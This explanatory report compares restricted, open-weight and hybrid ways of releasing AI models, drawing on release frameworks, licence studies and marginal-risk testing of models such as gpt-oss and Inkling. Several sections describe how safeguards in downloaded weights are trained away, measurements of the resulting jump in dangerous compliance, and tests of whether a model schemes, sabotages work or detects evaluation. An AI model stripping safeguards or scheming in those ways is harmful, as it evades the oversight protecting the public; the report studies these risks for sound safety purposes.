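# Choosing how to release an AI model: comparing restricted, open and hybrid strategies on safety, accessibility, transparency and innovation

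## What a release decision is and what is at stake in it

In a release decision, an AI developer chooses who may use a finished model, in what form and on what terms. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access to it, publish it for anyone to download, or combine the two, for instance by selling access first and publishing later. Large developers now face this choice with every new model.

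According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the American developer Anthropic's page for its newest model, the model is skilled enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build dangerous bioweapons. Anthropic sells the same model to programmers, financial analysts and scientists, so restricting such a model too tightly denies many people a useful tool. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that downloadable models "come with no undo button", so a developer that publishes one cannot take it back.

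### What a trained model consists of

The core of an AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs and adjust the weights slightly. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the general name for such learned numbers), according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so most of the debate about release is about them.

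Weights can't be used without inference code, which loads them and passes an input through them. The developer produces the weights by running separate training code on a body of training data. Documentation covers how the developer built the model and how it scored in tests. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as a filter that screens a request before the model receives it. A person who downloads the weights gets the first kind of safeguard and can train it away. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to remove safeguards, including further training on harmful material and deleting the code meant to block harmful uses.

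Running a model, or inference, means computing an output from an input. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples, which changes the weights to make the model better at a task such as drafting contracts. Both normally require the weights and suitable hardware. An API (application programming interface) lets customers use a model without having either, because their software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives the answers. The developer can log a request, charge for it, refuse it or close the customer's account. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API and keep the altered weights on their own servers.

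### Restricted, open and hybrid release

In a restricted release, the developer keeps the weights and controls use through an interface. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 this way on 9 November 2026. Subscribers use it in Anthropic's apps, and software developers pay $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. When the safeguards flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers instead. Anthropic also retains customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model with different safeguards and is available only to vetted cybersecurity and life-sciences users.

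Amazon's Ergo is an example of open release. Amazon (2026) introduced it on 1 December as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and said customers could run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Amazon also hosts Ergo on its cloud service Bedrock, as Millward (2026) noted in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. "Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open source". Bengio and colleagues reserve the latter term for models whose developers also release such things as training data and code, under terms that let people freely use, study, modify and share the result.

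A hybrid release opens some components and restricts others, or gives open access only to some users or only after a delay. Moonshot AI used this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It made the model available through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Until it released them, Moonshot could still have decided to keep them restricted.

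In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and bases each step on what the last one showed, so a delay alone is not enough. Moonshot announced its second date along with the first, which left little room for learning. Google has been more cautious with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it unveiled on 28 October. Selected cyber defenders got Carbon first, and Google plans to widen access through a programme called Fairwind before releasing the model to developers and consumers, on a date it has not named. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists the conditions for joining Fairwind: a background check, logged use, phishing-resistant login, a ban on passing access along, and use by internal security teams only. Google keeps the weights throughout, so Carbon's release is on the border between restricted and hybrid.

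### Four goods, and whose they are

Safety means fewer and smaller harms. It protects many people who never agreed to a model's terms of service, such as patients whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack. Accessibility, transparency and innovation mostly benefit people who use, study or sell models.

Developers can try to make a release safer by limiting what the model learns as well as by choosing who gets the weights. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of K3.1 Pro because it meant to publish the weights. Constantin reported that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot's previous open model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the public still got a much stronger hacking tool than it had before. Publishing the weights can also improve safety,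 because outsiders who study them may find flaws that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues accept this argument but add that this is not guaranteed.

Accessibility concerns who can use the model in practice, and a model that is free to download can still be hard to use. Few people own machines that could hold 3 trillion parameters, so most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro will reach it through an API and its price will matter to them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the price on Moonshot's own service as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. The people with most to gain from a downloadable model are those whom a large American or Chinese company has little reason to serve, such as speakers of minority languages, and those who cannot send confidential data to an outside server. Users who keep the model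 on their own disk are also protected from losing access to it, as happened to customers using Fable 5, an earlier version, for which Anthropic's list of announcements includes an apology.

Transparency is about who can learn how the developer made a model and how the model behaves. It directly serves researchers, auditors and regulators, and through them everyone who has to decide how far to trust the model. A release can reveal one of these without the other. An outsider who has the weights can freely test the model's behaviour, but Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Outsiders may learn more about how a model was made from a restricted release with a thorough technical report than from the weights alone.

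Innovation also has two parts that conflict. One is what others build on the model, such as a hospital's note-taking tool, a legal assistant, or a scientific study that needs access to the internals. The other is what developers are paid to invent. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and exclusive access is one way to earn that back. Some companies try to support both kinds of innovation through the licence. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave the examples of Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Anyone can download these models, but businesses that sell access to them and pass a threshold of $20 million need a separate agreement. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

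### From "open or closed" to a gradient

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day. The company released four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. Researchers disagreed about this approach. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found that developers closed or limited language models more often after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models, while models under six billion parameters mostly stayed close to fully open. A staged release can also fail, as it did in 2022 when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

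The balance between restricted and open release shifted again in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA in February and Llama 2 in July. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models begins with these two. Others could now build on weights that a very large company had paid to train. Once weights are in circulation, though, a licence mainly restrains people who choose to follow it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

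Solaiman's paper came out in the same month as the first LLaMA. It described six levels of access instead of treating release as a yes-or-no question, and drew the levels from systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer announces | Gopher (DeepMind) |
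| Gradual or staged | More with each stage | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights, without all the other components | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | BLOOM (BigScience) |

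The scale is slightly inconsistent because five of its levels describe a state and one, staged release, describes a movement between states. Solaiman treats user screening as a separate choice because a developer can screen users for a hosted model, an API or a download. Bengio and colleagues use a later, seven-level version that leaves out staged release and adds separate levels for fine-tuning through an API and for downloads with restrictions on use. The basic idea has lasted, and developers now have to say how far they will open a model, to whom and when. Özcan and colleagues want demonstrated safety to determine the answer for each model.

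Solaiman saw the central tension as between openness, which shares power, and closedness, which limits risk. Power is not one of the four goods and doesn't fit neatly under any of them. If a handful of companies decide who may use the best models, that is a problem of accessibility. If nobody outside can check those companies, it is also a problem of transparency, and if they abuse their position, it becomes one of safety. A comparison that scores only the four goods can easily count this concern three times or miss it altogether.

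### Who releases what in late 2026

The most capable models are restricted. Anthropic and OpenAI sell theirs through apps and APIs. Google does the same with Gemini 4 Argon, which has been available to all customers since 13 October, but reserves its stronger model, Carbon, for defenders. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

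The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (the maker of GLM-5.3) supply many of the leading open-weight models. Mistral in France and Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in the United States also publish weights. Releases that include the data and code come mostly from smaller organisations, such as the research institute Ai2 and the collective EleutherAI. According to Lambert, Nvidia publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

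Companies move between these camps, evidently deciding model by model and revising their decisions. OpenAI published open weights in August 2025 for the first time since GPT-2. Meta, whose Llama models had made open weights popular, went the other way in April 2026 and offered its new Muse Spark to selected partners in a private preview. Fortune (2026) judged that more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Four months later, Meta moved back towards open release by publishing Muse Glimmer and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Anthropic has never moved that far, but in less than three months it went from letting only a handful of organisations use its first Mythos-class model to selling a public version with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model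 for general use* (2026).

### The order of a comparison

A developer comparing release strategies has to start by listing the options in more detail than "open" and "closed", which are too coarse to score. The best option may be one that nobody has proposed yet. The developer then estimates how each option would affect safety, accessibility, transparency and innovation, and how certain those estimates are. The third step is to consider timing. A developer can widen a restricted release next month but can never withdraw published weights, so an option that looks slightly worse today may be worth choosing for the later choices it preserves. Only then can the developer sensibly weigh the goals against each other, because how much accessibility a given amount of safety is worth depends on the amounts available. The last step is to make the decision, which includes asking who is entitled to make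 it, since many of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

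## Listing the options that are really available

To list its options, a developer can break "open or closed" into three questions: which components to release, to which users, and when. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to everyone about two weeks after the API opened. Four sets of components, three groups of users and three dates make 36 combinations. Most are pointless, but a few are easy to overlook, such as publishing the training data of a model whose weights stay restricted.

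### Which components

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, its final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper, and copies of the weights saved during training. To reach a class, a developer must supply every required component under an open licence, meaning one that does not restrict use, except for raw training data, which can come under any licence or none.

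The framework separates completeness (how much the developer releases) from openness (on what terms). If the licence bans certain uses of the weights, the model doesn't qualify for any class, however much else the developer publishes. BLOOM's licence restricts use, so White and colleagues call it only "source-available", although Solaiman had placed it at the fully open end of the gradient.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a different threshold for openness. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make modification possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.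 The developer doesn't have to publish data that it cannot share, so a model trained on confidential medical records could meet the Definition without qualifying for Class I. A Class III release without training code does not meet the Definition. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, listed OLMo as compliant and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as non-compliant.

Both schemes end in a verdict. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, think a verdict hides too much, and treat each component as having its own degree of openness. They also count things outside the model, including the computing hardware, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, the records of how a system performs in use, and the people who build it. Their appendix compares ten models, six of them open-weight. These are some of the entries:

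| Model | Weights | Inference code | Training code | Training data | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Public | Public | Public | Partly open | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek R1 | Public | Public | Private | Private | Disclosed |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Public, restrictive licence | Public | Private | Private | Disclosed |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Public | Public | Private | Private | Private |
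| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Private | Private | Private | Private | Disclosed |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Private | Private | Private | Private | Private |

Of the ten developers, only Nvidia opened any training code or data. None published audit logs or ongoing performance figures. Google disclosed what hardware it used to train a restricted model, but Alibaba did not disclose this for an open-weight one. An outsider who knows only that a model is open-weight can infer that its inference code is probably public too, but very little else.

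*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes components from their attributes, which are licences, documentation and safeguards. It also distinguishes a model from the system around it. For instance, a developer that publishes weights could also publish its content filter, but people who download the weights would not have to run the filter.

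### Which users, and when

A developer has at least seven arrangements to choose from between keeping a model private and publishing everything. They differ mainly in which controls the developer keeps after release. It may be able to refuse a user or a request, monitor use, patch the model for people who already have it, revoke one user's access, or recall the model from everyone.

An API with monitoring preserves all five levers, because every request passes through the developer's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3. The company allowed generally safe uses such as extracting keywords, banned uses such as spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A developer can also cap the number of requests, which makes it harder for a customer to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

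With hosted fine-tuning, the developer can inspect the examples a customer uploads or limit the amount of training. Some customers will still try to train the safeguards away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the provider can detect this and cut the customer off, which is impossible once the weights are public. Removing safeguards from downloaded weights takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, and nobody has to test the altered model before using it.

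With vetted access, the developer also checks who the user is. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests recording an applicant's proposed use, past activities and funding. Vetted users can then get more access than ordinary customers, such as a research API with fewer limits on fine-tuning. Shevlane describes how outsiders can study a model's internals without holding the weights. The researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results.

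In a gated download, chosen recipients get the weights and run them on their own hardware. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might one day release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as custodians restrict access to medical databases. Seger and colleagues also suggest putting a unique fingerprint in each copy, which may help identify who leaked the weights but can't recover them. Developers can encrypt weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, though Shevlane considers controlling software on someone else's computer "an uphill struggle". The term "gated download" also covers much weaker restrictions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, uses it for a download page that records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

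A developer can let anyone download the weights under a restrictive licence, or publish them after a delay. The delay can be fixed, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or last until certain conditions are met, as in Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3.

The remaining option is to publish an older or smaller model and restrict the best one. xAI has published the weights of Grok 1 but not those of Grok 4.1. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 but sells access to stronger models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government can run gpt-oss on a classified network without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. This makes the government independent of OpenAI, which then has no control over how the model is used. Releasing a smaller model to withhold a dangerous ability can also withhold useful ones. Shevlane notes that the smaller versions of GPT-2 were generally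 worse at harmless tasks too.

| Arrangement | Refuse | Monitor | Patch | Revoke | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including training examples | Yes | Yes, but altered models may need retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access through an interface | Yes, users as well as requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gated download | Only before the download | Only if recipients report back | Only if recipients install it | By contract | By contract, from known recipients |
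| Weights under a restrictive licence | On paper | No | Only if users install it | On paper, for users it can identify | No |
| Weights after a delay | Until publication | Until publication | Until publication; then only if users install it | Until publication | Until publication |
| Older or smaller model published | Newest model only | Newest model only | Newest model; published one only if users install it | Newest model only | Newest model only |

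Even a full set of levers gives a developer limited control over a released model. Recalling a hosted model stops future use, but customers keep whatever it has already produced. Patching downloaded weights is harder than it looks in the table, because users have a reason to refuse the patch. Seger and colleagues point out that software updates usually improve the product, whereas safety updates often remove one of the model's abilities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models reflects these limits. Özcan and colleagues report that it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

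### How far a restrictive licence reaches

The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes open-weight licences that limit commercial use, volume and acceptable uses, require branding, and ban using the model to build a competitor. Such licences are still in the minority. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models carry permissive licences and 17.8% carry custom licences with use policies. A developer cannot easily combine a permissive licence with a list of banned uses, because permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights unconditionally.

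The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, justifies the choice of Apache 2.0 partly by arguing that restrictions can burden responsible users without stopping malicious ones.

Licence restrictions also have to carry over to copies of a model. People fine-tune a published model, compress it or merge it with another, then upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face under a licence label they choose. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured whether the original restrictions carry over. They collected records of 2.1 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced about a million links between models and their derivatives. Starting from 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, they followed 133,812 descendants and used a program to check whether each one's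 public licence information still showed such restrictions. The program was right on 95% of the 200 licences that the researchers had labelled for comparison.

The share of descendants that still showed restrictions halved every 1.31 steps of derivation. Starting from 100%, that leaves about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also looked at whether an outsider could tell from public records what terms applied. After a single step, this was already possible for only 38% of models. They put the "governance horizon", the point at which it is possible for fewer than 20% of descendants, at seven steps.

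*Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which follows licences from datasets through models to applications, found much the same. In one case, 314 of 321 applications had dropped the use restrictions, and permissive terms almost always replaced those that were lost.

Both studies measure how licences are documented, and neither shows how many people went on to do what the original licence forbade. A restriction can remain legally binding after everyone has stopped mentioning it. Documentation could also be improved. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule requiring uploaders to declare a licence, with "restrictive" as the default where no earlier terms were known. When the rule covered 75% of the models with missing information, the horizon moved from seven steps to about 20 on average, with simulated results ranging from eight to more than 30. For now, a restrictive licence mainly influences companies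 that a developer could find and sue, so for a developer worried about criminals, this option is effectively open release.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use a model but prevent them from copying or altering it in ways the developer has not approved. Shevlane starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use to write an essay or sort messages. A developer who hosts the model instead of publishing the file lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

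Developers could instead try to publish some information and withhold the dangerous part. Shevlane argues that this rarely works, because no amount of information permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried it with the chatbot DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Information also spreads from one recipient to the next. A hosted service avoids these problems because the developer can set rules about particular uses and change them as it learns more.

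Critics object that structured access gives a great deal of power to companies with something to sell. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules for access, or that an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may use what. Shevlane also doubts that publishing weights spreads power as widely as people assume. Users are free to use the model but have no say over how others use it, and those who already have power may benefit most. Employees, for example, can't use surveillance software on their boss. Structured access can therefore coexist with shared control but doesn't guarantee it, since a company that hosts its own model and writes its own rules still has the power that critics fear.

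*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access merely moves the security problem to less visible places. This is a serious argument against a general policy of closing open-weight models. How strongly it applies to a single developer depends on whether the people that developer turns away can get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Whether narrower access can replace openness

Seger and colleagues examine three claimed benefits of openness and ask whether other measures could provide each one at less risk. One benefit is outside scrutiny, including searching for abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. Proposed substitutes include giving selected auditors a research API or a gated download, and rewarding members of the public who report failures. OpenAI tried such rewards for ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, which seemed to add little to what its own testers had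 found. Those testers may have been thorough, or outsiders may have been unable to investigate very deeply without the weights.

How much access technical progress requires depends on the work. Openness helps most with building new applications, and Seger and colleagues offer plugins and gated downloads as partial substitutes. Safety researchers can often measure a model's behaviour through an ordinary API, but they need fine-tuning access to change that behaviour and almost complete access to study the model's internals. The weights alone help less with work on the most powerful new models, which also takes computing power, data and staff that few outsiders have.

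The last benefit is wider control over AI. Seger and colleagues accept that downloads let more people adapt models, but note that the original developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products. They also argue that openness gives the general public little say in decisions about AI. Their substitutes, such as citizens' assemblies and government regulation, are not forms of access, so a developer can't supply this benefit just by designing a better API.

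Defenders of openness can object that the substitutes depend on the developer's goodwill. A critic who has downloaded the weights needs nobody's permission, and the developer cannot end the research if the results are embarrassing. Seger and colleagues concede much of this. They expect developers to favour collaborators who support their market interests, and warn that a company could pick a friendly auditor. They also describe "independence by permissions", in which academics do sound work but can study only what the developer chooses to show them. They propose that a body with members from several sectors allocate access. The objection is strong when access is voluntary, but weaker when such a body or a law guarantees it.

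### Comparing like with like

These arguments often mistakenly compare an ideal version of one option with a flawed version of another. Seger and colleagues come close to doing this when they compare open release, with all its known problems, with research APIs that they admit were "not yet fully realized". Advocates of openness make the opposite mistake if they claim that open-weight models in general let others reproduce the work. Five of the six open-weight models that Nobel and colleagues examined had private training code and data.

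A developer can avoid this by describing every option as it would actually run it, with the staff and budget it has. For example, "research access" is too vague to score, but the developer could score a plan to give the weights to 20 university groups from March. Under that plan, an outside panel would choose the groups, and the developer could end the contract only for a breach. Critics could later check whether the developer had kept to the plan.

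## Estimating safety: how much risk each option adds

Once a developer has described how it would run each option, it can estimate how much harm each would cause. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and older AI models, so the useful measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that people should judge open release this way, by how much it raises or lowers a risk compared with the alternatives.

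Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 criminal gangs try to break into hospital networks each year and 2% succeed, causing 20 break-ins. A developer finds that its model would raise the success rate to 5%. If it published the weights and every gang used them, there would be 50 break-ins. Hospitals could also use the model to find and fix weaknesses. If that prevented a fifth of the break-ins, 40 would remain, so publishing would add 20 a year. To make this estimate, the developer has to name a threat and an actor, set a baseline (the 20 break-ins that happen anyway), measure how much the model raises the success rate, and subtract the break-ins that defences prevent.

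Real developers don't have figures like these. They can rarely count attackers or predict what defenders will do. Most of the evidence concerns the rise from 2% to 5%, and even that comes from test scores rather than actual break-ins.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the estimate of added risk into six steps. They adapted these from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They then applied the steps to two threats, automated searches for software flaws and fake sexual images of real people.

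| Step | Question | Searching for software flaws | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Attackers have long used automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
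| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Layered security, patching, rewards for reporting flaws | Takedowns by online platforms |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known successful use by attackers | Non-experts can easily make images of a particular person; there are documented victims |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, with the same models and better access to their own systems | Only partly, by acting against specialised models and against distribution |
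| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could overturn the estimate? | Attackers might get better tools than defenders | Models already in circulation stay usable, whatever safeguards later ones have |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. Both results are about narrow threats. They also object to studies that treat "cybersecurity" as a single risk, because threats such as writing malware need their own analysis.

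Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the framework. Each study dealt with one kind of misuse, such as phishing, disinformation or biological weapons, and six of the seven left steps incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased it. The gaps help explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. One team found that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. How alarming that is depends on whether people could already find the information online. Two studies from early 2024 used a person with a web browser as the baseline and found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.

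Such estimates go out of date quickly. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines' account of how it decides on releases, says Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a strong hacking tool. A developer repeating the 2024 analysis today could not assume that open models add little to the search for flaws, though it might still find that they help defenders more than attackers.

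A developer can compare a release with the world as it is to see whether the release makes things worse. For choosing between options, such as published weights and an API, comparing them with each other is more useful. Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline, but warn that the second comparison requires examining carefully how well the API's safeguards work.

They also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or consider what is lost by withholding a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers have not made full use of the framework either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models as unclear.

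### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated harm by counting how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method is flawed because attackers who have the weights can train the refusals away and then train the model further for their task. In worst-case testing, the developer does this first and measures what the altered model can do.

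Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference removing a model's safeguards makes. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model they recorded how often it complied with dangerous requests, such as questions about biological weapons, and how many harmless but related multiple-choice questions it answered correctly. They multiplied these figures to get a rough measure of "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between this measure before and after testers remove the safeguards.

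Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' accuracy on the biology questions, which was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. But it raised their compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%. Almost all the Llama models scored below 0.05 with safeguards, whatever their size, but larger models scored higher once the safeguards were removed. A developer that tests only the released version can therefore conclude that its largest model is about as safe as its smallest.

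Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. They studied two families of models with ordinary safeguards, and a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One of their two techniques lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. The other caused almost no loss, but they could not apply it to the 405-billion-parameter model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* adds that with the largest models this kind of removal is uncertain and can often degrade the result. It would be wiser for developers to measure such damage than to rely on it. In mid-2025 Dombrowski's team found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had measured it.

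### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and separately in cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking puzzles. They did not test for AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level.

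The baselines were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and OpenAI's restricted model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most help an attacker could get from a hosted model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

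| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better |
| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
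| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both solved none without hints | Not compared |

Results from the released model can mislead. It scored zero on the test with long answers because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Further training improved hacking much less. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

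OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much, and it published the weights. It probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open models, because it did not give them the same extra training. But it may have understated what a better-equipped attacker could get out of the model, because it trained on fairly little data and used simple tools. The scores don't measure how easy the model is to run or alter, which also affects risk.

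The conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats results from the same release as a sign of urgency. On one biology test, gpt-oss scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and the best open and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. The step from existing models to gpt-oss was therefore small, but existing models were already close to experts on that test. The Centre for Future Generations objects that OpenAI's comparison relied on a changing baseline and an internal framework, without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. The criticism of oversight is fair because OpenAI made the decision alone, though it published enough about its method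 for outsiders to challenge it.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the full weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. It previewed a lighter version, Inkling-Small, at the same time but withheld its weights until after testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. By the end of the month, it had released both models and described how it had assessed them.

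The company's internal tests had three parts. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including cases where the models acted as agents with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Both models' results were similar to other open-weight models' results in all three parts.

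Four outside organisations tested Inkling before Thinking Machines released it. Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme, sabotage its work or notice that it was being tested. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities. From these results, Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

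Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's and did more than compare scores. Thinking Machines wrote that a model can add risk without advancing the frontier, and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

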